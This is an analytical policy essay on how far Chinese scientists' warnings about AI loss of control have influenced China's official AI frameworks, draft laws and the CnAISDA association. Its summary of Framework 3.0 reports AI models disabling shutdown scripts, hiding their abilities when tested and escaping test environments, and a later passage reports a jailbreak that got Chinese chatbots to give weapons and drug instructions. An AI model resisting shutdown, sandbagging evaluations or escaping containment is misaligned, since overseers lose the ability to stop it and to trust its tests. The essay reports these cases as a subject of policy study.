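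Legislation has lagged behind. In October 2025 the legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. The new clause on AI has the force of law but, as Concordia AI points out, creates no new legal requirements. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents. These require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. That phrase need not refer to a catastrophe, since it would also cover an agent that deletes the wrong files.

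Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 is the highest-ranking text to mention loss of control of AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it his first known use of the term *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") specifically about AI, which implies that the April 2025 readout did not contain the term. He had used it in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

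The official English text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026) leaves much room for interpretation. Xi's first point was about innovation. Under his second, on security, he asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He then objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions. The phrase about loss of control comes near the end, in a sentence about making oversight "precise and effective", and he didn't say who might lose control of what.

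Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. She sees a further hint of this in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks", because inherent risks include flaws in a model's design. But she is not convinced that he shares the international safety community's worry about machines with the wrong goals. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, described human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgement in an age of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group was struck by how prominent the risks were in the speech, since Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it only in passing.

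Two months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further than Xi. Its preface warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses each improvement to make the next. Whether this will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it "requires attention and vigilance". The framework calls for research into shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (*zainanxing fengxian*, 灾难性风险). It also calls for prompt action against dangers to "human survival and development", though this comes last in a list that starts with the public's lawful rights and interests.

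A boxed passage describes recent behaviour by AI models. Some had reportedly disabled shutdown scripts so they could keep working. Others had noticed that they were being tested and hidden their abilities, and models had broken out of test environments into real outside systems. The drafters concluded that this behaviour raised new doubts about whether people could control and interrupt AI, and whether safety tests could be trusted. The scientists' Shanghai statement had raised much the same concern in July 2025.

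On 14 September 2026, the foreign ministry's spokesperson dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". The same day TC260, another state body, released the framework, which gave a warning similar to the Americans'. A law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) said the framework was not mandatory but that regulators might follow it.

### Demand by demand

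In the table below, "adopted" means the official text accepts the principle, even if it is not binding. "Softened" means the text contains a weaker version or treats the matter as a risk to watch.

| Scientists' demand | Initiative, 2023 | Third Plenum, 2024 | Politburo readout, 2025 | Action Plan, 2025 | Frameworks, 2025–26 | Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Xi's speech, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
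| Keep AI under human control | Adopted | Softened: "oversight" | Softened: "controllable" | Softened: a safety framework | Adopted | Softened: monitoring and emergency response | Adopted |
| Red lines that no system may cross | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Softened: research into shared norms | Absent | Absent |
| Limits on self-replication | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Softened: named as a danger | Absent | Absent |
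| A third of AI research budgets for safety | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Halt the development of superintelligence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent; innovation is the "first priority" | Absent; explores paths to AGI | Absent |
| Warning of human extinction | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Softened: risks to "human survival and development" | Absent | Absent |

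Of the scientists' demands, the state has adopted only the one for human control, which is the easiest to accept. Few people would argue in public for AI that nobody controls, so agreement on this point is weak evidence of how much anyone fears losing control.

The official documents and the scientists' statements differ most clearly on what should happen when a system misbehaves. The Oxford signatories wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately. TC260 recommended having a way to shut systems down in an extreme situation, but left open who must use it and when. One of the Beijing red lines was that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers, whereas Framework 3.0 describes models that mislead their testers as a "challenge" for governance.

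No official text makes a demand on budgets comparable to the scientists'. The closest is the *People's Daily* call for research into safety technology, but that is only a commentary and gives no figure. Chinese policy on superintelligence runs counter to what the scientists ask for. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reported after Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington that neither government had agreed to slow anything down, although Xi had repeated there that AI must stay under human control.

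### Shared words, different aims

Colville, of the China Media Project, argues that similar vocabulary has misled Western analysts. His main evidence is the 2025 standard on generative AI, whose list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". The safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 included "red-teaming", which means testing a model with questions meant to provoke unsafe answers. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in the pledge a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards. But the standard also requires red-teaming, and many of the answers it treats as unsafe are political. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so Colville reasons that the companies knew it was coming when they signed the pledge.

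The sample test questions marketed as a supplement to the standard show how broadly "safety" can be defined. They treat Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". In them, academic research and public art can count as terrorism and extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China as a threat to national security. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied with statements about the government's good work and named no programmes. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government initiatives. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines the year before.

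Companies must register a model with the internet regulator before launching it to the public, and Colville says the model must meet the regulator's standards. His strongest point is this contrast between what the state enforces and what it only publishes. A developer whose chatbot discusses Taiwan freely may be unable to launch it, while Framework 3.0's warning about recursive self-improvement is voluntary guidance.

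In a second article, published in late 2025, Colville tested whether Chinese models were safe in the Western sense. His team used a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier to get DeepSeek and Alibaba models to give instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives. He also quoted an official expert commentary that said Framework 2.0 would help China "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and let Chinese AI expand abroad. Colville accepts that some of the scientists may be sincere, but doubts that the government shares their priorities.

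The test results are worrying but less informative about the official position than the standard. They show that two companies had weak safeguards within months of the first detailed official warning about AI and weapons knowledge. Regulators may have cared about the problem but not yet dealt with it. The commentary is also only one of several. Another, on the regulator's own website, described the principle of preventing loss of control as a guard against AI "breaking loose" and threatening human survival.

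Sheehan and Singer accept that content control has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and is likely to remain so. They also think China gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice. They disagree with Colville about whether the passages on catastrophe are meant seriously.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the frameworks are addressed primarily to Chinese officials and developers. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly, meeting the following week, would have been a better occasion for propaganda. Ten days after the release, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Some evidence suggests a foreign audience too. The first two versions both came with official English translations, and the drafters described the first as a way of carrying out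 Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Still, Sheehan and Singer's conclusion seems right, since a document meant only to impress foreigners would not need a programme of standards to support it.

Censorship and fear of runaway AI are also compatible. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too. The Party already tests chatbots for disloyalty, so it has an obvious reason to worry about a machine that disables its own shutdown script. Framework 3.0 lists both concerns along with others, such as foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. Colville is right that readers can't tell from the word *anquan* (safety or security) which of these a Chinese official has in mind. But the passages on shutdown and self-improvement describe the danger in such detail that they can't plausibly be about censorship.

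### Why similar wording proves less than it seems

The official texts borrow from one another. The formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response appears in Xi's remarks of April 2025, in the Five-Year Plan and in Xi's Shanghai speech. Framework 3.0 repeats a long passage from the speech almost word for word, from the laws and monitoring systems to the promise that AI will always stay under human control. Chinese officials are expected to echo the leader, so four documents with the same formula are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Xi also seems to have borrowed from the regulator. His "inherent and secondary risks" are categories from the regulator's frameworks, and version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle ten months before he used the phrase about AI.

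A resemblance between an official text and a scientists' statement also does not show that one came from the other. The idea that an AI might improve itself beyond human control had circulated abroad long before any of these documents. Some of the detail in Framework 3.0 comes from events. Framework 3.0 cites industry reports of models breaking into real systems, as OpenAI agents had done in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A regulator could have written the passage from news reports without reading an IDAIS statement.

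Some of the wording may also serve other purposes. Lu suggests that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign customers that they share international concerns. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the annual updates are a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence over AI policy. The wording could also soften again. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a policy that has swung between control and growth depending on how strong China's leaders believed the country's technology and economy were.

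The best evidence that the party-state shares the scientists' view would be a high-ranking document that clearly describes catastrophe to a Chinese audience, and none of these texts meets all three criteria. The Third Plenum decision is high-ranking and addresses a Chinese audience, but it is vague. Xi's Shanghai speech also carries high rank and mentions loss of control, but he gave it to an international conference. The frameworks describe the danger clearly to a Chinese audience, but technical bodies issued them. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* suggested in May 2026 that the government was considering AI safety but had not made up its mind. That would explain why it lets a standards body describe the danger in detail while the Five-Year Plan stays vague.

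Internal documents might settle the matter, but outsiders don't see them, and the published readout of a Politburo session is only a summary. Zheng Nanning, who lectured at the April 2025 session, warned publicly three months later that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, but if so, the officials who wrote the readout left it out.

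## How far scientists have shaped China's AI policy

Finding out whether scientists shaped official policy requires tracing an idea through China's rulemaking process, because similar wording alone can't show that they did.

### How AI rules are made

Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, worked backwards from three regulations, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, and generative AI, to the people and events behind their clauses. He pictures the process as a funnel with four layers:

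1. Real-world roots: a change in technology, business or society creates a problem, and economic conditions limit what regulators can afford to do about it. ChatGPT's success prompted the rules on generative AI.
2. Xi Jinping and Party ideology: the leader's priorities determine what counts as a problem and exclude some solutions.
3. The world of ideas: scholars, AI scientists, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue about the problem and propose answers.
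4. The Party and state bureaucracies: ministries compete to have their own versions adopted, and turn proposals into rules.

A proposal can move back and forth between these layers many times. Scholars take part mainly in the world of ideas, but some also help the bureaucracy draft policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the work on all three regulations and often used experts from think tanks under other ministries. Sheehan's list of notable scholars includes Xue Lan and his Tsinghua colleague Liang Zheng, but not Andrew Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin.

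In 2023 Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had directed these regulations. State media often credit Xi with policies in other fields but had not done so here, and many provisions seemed to come from academics and think tanks. Sheehan thought AI policy was unusually open to debate because the questions were technical and new, and no ministry had spent decades defending an interest in them. He also noted that scholars have less latitude on politically sensitive subjects. They may therefore have less room to debate AI now that Xi speaks about it regularly.

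Two of Sheehan's examples show traceable influence, one on what a regulation requires and the other on the terminology regulators use. Academics and journalists documented how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into exploitative and dangerous conditions, and regulators added protections for these workers to the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms. The technology company Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", which had become politically toxic, and regulators used Tencent's term in the title of their 2022 rules.

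Xue's position also seems to have a weakness under this model. His most important AI post is on an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministry issued China's early AI principles, but it did not co-sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis, so it had little part in the first binding rules.

### What would show influence

Showing that scientists changed a policy requires evidence that they proposed the idea before officials did, that it reached people with power, that the policy then changed in the direction they wanted, and that other causes do not explain the change equally well.

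China's regulator created its algorithm registry in 2021 to keep track of algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The scientists who met in Oxford asked governments to register powerful AI models in October 2023, so the fact that China requires developers to register is not evidence that they influenced its policy.

Checking the dates is easier than ruling out other causes. Scholars send officials confidential memoranda, so an idea may have reached policymakers in ways outsiders can't see. The public record can make a claim of influence more or less likely, but it can seldom refute one.

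### "Under human control"

The best-known possible example of scientists' influence on policy is the phrase about keeping AI under human control. Xue's committee published eight principles for AI governance in June 2019, including that AI should be safe and controllable. In September 2021 it added ethical norms, which made people ultimately responsible for AI and whose wording on human control reappeared in Xi's initiative two years later. The committee reports to a ministry, so its wording could have reached the initiative that way.

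But Xi had already called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" in a 2018 speech, the year before the committee published its principles. The experts may have elaborated on his phrase when they wrote the norms, and he may later have adopted their elaboration. Their contribution would then be the part about human beings, which Xi's original wording lacked. That addition matters because "controllable" alone could mean merely that the Chinese state controls the technology.

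The drafters of the initiative could also have taken the phrase from arms control. The foreign ministry issued the initiative, and its Department of Arms Control coordinates the ministry's work on AI, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. Diplomats at the United Nations have debated human control over autonomous weapons since 2014. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, which Concordia AI summarised, China still demands human control over weapon systems. Since the drafters could have drawn on either source, the committee probably contributed to the phrase's rise but can't be given sole credit. Xi used the phrase again at the White House in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

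"Agile governance", the approach Xue described to Sanders, is another term from the committee's 2019 principles that has spread. Concordia AI reported that the State Council's information office called for agile governance of AI in a May 2025 white paper on national security. Xue did not invent the term, which the World Economic Forum had promoted before the committee used it, but he has long argued for the approach. His influence is more plausible here than with "human control", because "agile governance" is a less obvious term. But it concerns how quickly officials should regulate, not whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

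### The generative AI rules of 2023

The regulator published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. The draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which is close to impossible for a model trained on text from millions of websites. It would also have required the model's output to be true and accurate, although chatbots regularly invent facts. Scholars, companies and officials then debated how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry.

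The final version, issued in July, was much milder. It required providers to take effective measures to improve their data, whereas the draft had demanded a guarantee, and it exempted models that developers did not offer to the public. It also called for equal emphasis on development and security. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) also describes the revision as significant.

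The regulator invited comments on the draft and changed it after scholars had criticised it in public. But their influence is hard to separate from other pressures. Companies were lobbying for looser rules, and the economy was weak after the COVID-19 lockdowns. Singer and colleagues attribute the new emphasis on innovation to the Party's desire for growth, and the state planning agency, which has an interest in growth, co-signed the final text. Scholars may have told the regulator which clauses were unworkable, but officials had strong reasons to relax the rules anyway. The delivery workers are a clearer case, because the platforms had no commercial reason to ask for limits on their own algorithms.

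Even if scholars deserve most of the credit, they were arguing for fewer restrictions on AI, and the regulation was mainly about content. The episode shows that officials can listen to experts whose advice suits industry and the economy, but not that they would listen to advice that could hurt either one.

The standard that supports these rules shows less influence from the scientists. It is formally voluntary, but in practice developers have to meet it when they register a model. An early technical document listed several dangers of advanced models that concerned the scientists: deception, self-replication, and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. According to Concordia AI, the drafters dropped this passage when they turned the document into a draft national standard, and did not restore it in the final version of April 2025.

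### The drafts of an AI law

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for the legislature. Scholars responded with their own drafts. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui released the first that August, and DigiChina published a translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). The draft proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of AI products that would need a permit.

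Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law led a rival draft in 2024, the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. It set out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse, and let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in her talk *AI Policy in China*, pointed to provisions in both drafts relevant to the safety of the most advanced models. An updated expert draft in 2025 added protection for whistleblowers and extended ethics reviews, according to *AI Safety in China #20*.

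The scholars wrote these drafts in response to the State Council's announcement, so the drafts were not the source of the idea of a law. The scholars also disagreed about what the law should do. A 2024 journal symposium, *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues), brought several of the drafters together. Its editors wrote that most academics now wanted faster legislation, but that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still much disputed.

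The government then slowed its work on a comprehensive AI law. The State Council's plan for 2025 no longer mentioned a draft AI Law and referred only to "advancing legislative work" for AI's healthy development. In essays for the *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, Zhang Linghan argued that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. She expected officials to update existing laws, such as the one on road traffic, and to issue small, targeted rules before attempting a comprehensive law. A year later, in *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang Linghan, 2026), she presented this piecemeal approach as China's distinctive strength. She may well be right about the merits, but a lead author of a draft law was explaining why the state did not need to hurry, which suggests that a scholar in her position adapts to official decisions at least as much as she shapes them.

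In late 2025, Zhou Hui published a long essay that called existing AI rules fragmented and weakly enforced, and rejected the idea of developing first and regulating later. He cited leading AI scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He proposed a legal "safety valve" that would allow the State Council, once a comprehensive law was in place, to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies under strict conditions. Concordia AI reports that he also conceded there was no consensus among Chinese lawyers on whether the country needed a comprehensive law now.

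Zhou's essay is the clearest sign that warnings of catastrophe have reached people who draft Chinese law. His safety valve resembles a proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks*, where Yao and Xue asked governments to prepare for a halt to dangerous development. The proposal has passed from the scientists to a senior legal scholar, so in Sheehan's terms it is still in the world of ideas.

In 2026 the state became more interested in a law again:

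- In March, Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026).
- In April a senior official in the legislature's law office set out what MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) called a tailored approach.
- In May the State Council's annual plan promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation", as the National Law Review reported.
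- On 3 November the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, held a press conference at which it promised the same. The business magazine Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national AI law.

This revival had causes other than the scholars' efforts, though those efforts continued, and Concordia AI covered new expert drafts in October 2026. Chinese courts were facing a growing number of cases that involved AI, according to *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Phoebe Zhang, 2026), and judges need clear rules regardless of anyone's views on superintelligence. Companies want to know what they are liable for. The government also described the law partly as an aid to industry. When the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, listed the year's legislative work in May, he put the AI law under the promotion of technological innovation, beside a law for the "low-altitude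 economy" of drones and air taxis, the news site Huanqiu reported.

The drafts could still matter a great deal, because officials who have to write a comprehensive law will probably consult the people who have been drafting one for three years. If the eventual bill includes Zhou's suspension power, that would be good evidence that the scientists' warnings had affected Chinese law.

### How CnAISDA came about

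The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the scientists' most visible achievement. It traces back to the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, where China and 28 other signatories, including the European Union, signed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Britain and the United States also announced the first government AI safety institutes there. According to Singer and colleagues, these institutes gave a small group of well-connected Chinese experts, including Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a model to copy.

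For seven months there was no public sign that China would follow. Then, in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, and several Chinese panellists said they would like such an institute. The next month the Party's Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system. The decision did not mention an institute, but some observers took it as encouragement.

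Several groups then tried to become the Chinese institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent such an institute. Zeng Yi, who was especially active, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as the rough equivalent of an institute. He later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing. Rumours of an official national body circulated for the rest of the year, but nobody announced one.

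The announcement came in Paris in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted it. The government had not chosen between the rivals. It had let them combine, in a network with eight founding members:

| Member | Type |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University |
| Peking University | University |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute |
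| Beijing Academy of AI | State-backed laboratory |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed institute |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research centre under the industry ministry |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research centre under the industry ministry |

Unlike the network's other members, CCID had played little part in international discussions of AI, and much of its work is for industry associations and the defence industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or speak for development among so many advocates of safety. Tsinghua is the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number.

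Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support". The planning agency official who later confirmed this is a better source, because Fu was helping to launch the association and had left government long before. Neither explained what the support was, but it evidently did not include much money. In October 2025, eight months after the launch, AI Frontiers found that the association still had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. It also tests new models for dangerous abilities, while CnAISDA had no testing duties.

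### What CnAISDA has done since

Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence. They wanted to see how seriously the top leaders took the dangers of the most advanced models, and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were modest. CnAISDA held well-attended panels with foreign experts, some on technical subjects such as how states could verify an agreement. It also reissued the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and severe risks. DeepSeek had signed the original but was absent from the new version. According to AI Frontiers, no Chinese company had yet fulfilled the similar international commitments that some had signed since the Seoul summit of 2024.

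A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on the safety of advanced AI and critical infrastructure. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three categories of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his Tsinghua team's progress on automated tests for advanced models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for grading the maturity of an organisation's safety practices.

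The association now brings together people who do technical work on safety, but its members do that work under their own names. CAICT runs its own safety evaluations of Chinese models and invited companies to register for the latest round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Participants at the July meeting, held almost a year and a half after the association's launch, also discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety institutions. One of the co-hosts, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, belongs to the Party's publishing group for foreign audiences, which fits the association's international focus.

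According to the same report, the association deals with foreign institutes "representing China", but this can't mean that it speaks for the government in negotiations. Concordia AI reported that when China and Britain held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2025, the foreign ministry led a Chinese delegation with officials from four other agencies. Its account does not mention CnAISDA. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) found that neither China nor the United States had a body that combined the ability to test models with authority over policy. CnAISDA had been the obvious Chinese candidate but had not become such a body by then.

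### Why the government backed it

The circumstances of the launch support Singer and colleagues' view that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China, and DigiChina interpreted the launch as an attempt to be included in such discussions. By the Paris summit, ten jurisdictions had institutes. CnAISDA meets foreigners but can't inspect Chinese laboratories, as one would expect if the government wanted little more than to participate.

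Events since then have strengthened this explanation. In July 2026 the government launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding countries. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing ceremony and Xi gave a speech the next day, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Two days after the ceremony, CnAISDA held its closed-door evening meeting. The Chinese state can evidently build an institution quickly when it considers one important, and it has given far more political support to one for global cooperation than to one for safety.

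The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris called for scientific consensus on red lines, and for early warnings about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks before CnAISDA, and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. A government that only wanted a seat could have done the same. The emphasis on these risks very probably came from Yao, Xue and their colleagues, who had been signing statements on the subject for more than a year.

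The idea of an institute came from the British and American governments, and the Chinese government approved one because it wanted international standing. The scientists provided the focus on catastrophe and most of the people. Without them, China would probably still have created some counterpart, but a ministry might have run it, and it might have focused on technical standards for industry.

Singer and colleagues also suggested that the group might be influencing Xi, because the Politburo's second study session on AI came two months after the Paris launch. The evidence is weak. The session's lecturer, Zheng Nanning, came from a university outside CnAISDA, and the emergency systems that Xi asked for resemble the Party's usual approach to public safety. The scientists' success in Paris may have helped, but the session's readout would look much the same either way.

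### Zhang Ya-Qin's claim

The most direct claim of influence comes from Zhang Ya-Qin, who said after the Venice meeting that governments including China's had used the IDAIS statements as a reference. He is well placed to know, since he helped found the dialogues and knows many of the people involved, but he also has good reason to view the dialogues favorably.

Some evidence supports what he said. Officials had met the scientists in Beijing that March, according to the organisers, and the regulator's first framework listed two of the same dangers as the Beijing red lines. The framework's drafters could easily have consulted that statement.

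But no official Chinese text is known to cite an IDAIS statement, and the drafters had many other sources. Officials also heard from foreign scientists directly. Geoffrey Hinton, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during the 2025 Shanghai conference, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. If a later Chinese document contains one of his arguments, it will be hard to tell whether the drafters got it from him, from Yao or from a newspaper.

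Tracing policy to a particular source requires more distinctive evidence, such as shared wording. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organises, published a report co-led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It called for consensus on uncontrollable risks that could threaten "human survival and development", and for emergency protocols under which countries would suspend dangerous experiments. Concordia AI thought at the time that the report could affect the regulator's views. Version 3.0 of the regulator's framework, published ten months after the report, contains the same phrase about survival and development.

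Version 2.0 of the framework, which included the principle of preventing loss of control, appeared two months before Zeng's report, so the report is weak evidence that scientists shaped the framework. The experts may have borrowed the regulator's language to make their proposals more acceptable. According to Concordia AI, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

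Zhang's claim is therefore plausible in the modest form he gave it. Using a statement as a reference only means consulting it, so officials who read the Beijing red lines and rejected most of them would also have used them as a reference.

### Demands that went nowhere

The scientists' failures are easier to document. No official text has taken up the demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety. Neither has Yao's own association, CnAISDA, whose document presented in Paris only encouraged countries to invest more in safety research. Yao and Xue presumably knew by then which requests would embarrass an association that depended on official goodwill.

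The Beijing signatories proposed international audits of national regulations. Nothing suggests that the Chinese government has considered this proposal, and it would be surprising if it had. The call to prohibit superintelligence has had no visible effect either.

The experts disagreed about open-source models, and the state sided with Fu Ying, who had defended such models. Some people speculated in 2026 that safety concerns would lead regulators to stop companies from releasing their models openly, but according to Trivium China, Xi signalled in a July speech that China would not abandon open source. The popularity of Chinese models abroad gives Beijing a commercial and diplomatic advantage that it wants to keep. Fu's advice happened to match this interest, so the state's agreement with her is weak evidence that she influenced it.

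### Vocabulary, institutions, binding rules and priorities

The evidence of scientists' influence is strongest for official vocabulary. Xue's committee probably helped establish "under human control" and "agile governance" as official terms, though it invented neither idea. Adopting a phrase commits officials to little, and they remain free to decide what it means. In 2024 Xue led the drafting of a paper that called AI *safety* a global public good, a year before the government's action plan used almost the same phrase for AI itself.

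The scientists have also influenced institutions. They helped shape CnAISDA, which gives them an ongoing way to meet foreign governments and researchers. But their influence here is limited, because CnAISDA lacks money and powers.

There is good evidence that scholars can affect binding rules on AI, but that evidence comes from subjects such as the treatment of delivery workers. No binding Chinese rule is known to contain a provision on catastrophic risk that can be traced to the scientists. The one passage that might have led to such a provision was deleted from the generative AI standard.

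The scientists' influence is hardest to see in the government's priorities. If the government had adopted their ranking of dangers, it would have staffed its safety institute before founding a 29-country organisation for cooperation. It might also have described its planned AI law as protection against disaster. The scientists' ideas have advanced furthest where they suited something the government already wanted, such as growth or international standing. One would expect this pattern from well-connected lobbyists with limited power. If the scientists had been announcing decisions the leadership had already made, more of their burdensome demands should have become policy by now.

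## How expert advice fared in other areas of Chinese policy

China's AI policy is too new for anyone to know how most of the scientists' demands will turn out. In some other fields the outcome is known, and participants have since described what experts advised and how leaders responded. Experts in those fields sometimes anticipated policy, sometimes agreed with it and sometimes were punished for disagreeing with it.

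### Nuclear testing

Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons programme, at first opposed arms control. In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked him to assess the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Zhu called the ban a "big scam" meant to keep China from getting the bomb, and advised the government to learn to test underground. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping overruled the heads of the weapons programme and ended China's atmospheric tests. In *Controlled Exchanges*, a history of arms control talks between Chinese and American scientists, Zuoyue Wang (2019) argues that the weapons scientists learned from this how suddenly international politics could change their work. They expected a ban on all tests to come next, so they had a professional reason to study arms control whether or not they believed in it.

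In May 1988 the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who chaired an arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, met about 30 Chinese scientists and defence analysts in Beijing. A formal meeting followed in October, with six Chinese participants. Both sides treated the talks as unofficial. In 2012 Hu Side, one of the six, wrote that Zhu had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Hu also wrote that he and his colleagues reported to Zhu every night during the October meeting, and that Zhu suggested what they should ask and which opinions they should express. The Americans did not have this account during the talks, when it could have helped them judge whose opinions they were hearing.

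The Chinese scientists' statements could also be a poor guide to later policy. At the May meeting, one participant said China would rather have a quota of tests for each nuclear power than a complete ban, because it needed tests to check that its weapons worked. But China signed a complete ban eight years later.

In the meantime, China had acquired a community of arms control specialists. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, attributes its growth mainly to official negotiations. China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980, and its diplomats needed technical help to answer other countries' proposals. The foreign ministry's disarmament staff grew from a division of five officials in 1982 to a department of about 40 by the late 1990s. Foreign exchanges played a smaller part, but they trained many of the first specialists. Early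 visitors to a Stanford University programme later founded research programmes at leading Chinese institutions. The number of Chinese participants in a conference series that started in Beijing in 1988 rose from 58 that year to 97 by 2000. Li Bin, a physicist from a weapons institute who had held a fellowship at Princeton and MIT, joined China's delegation to the test-ban talks in 1996, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Chinese Nuclear Thinking*.

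The talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ran from January 1994 to August 1996 and divided the Chinese specialists. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), reconstruct the argument from interviews and public documents. The weapons scientists and much of the military said China was "not technically ready" to sign, though they did not oppose a treaty in principle. The foreign ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that signing would help create the peaceful conditions its economy needed. The leaders sided with the ministry. Gill and Medeiros think the leaders had probably decided in principle by 1993, before the negotiations opened.

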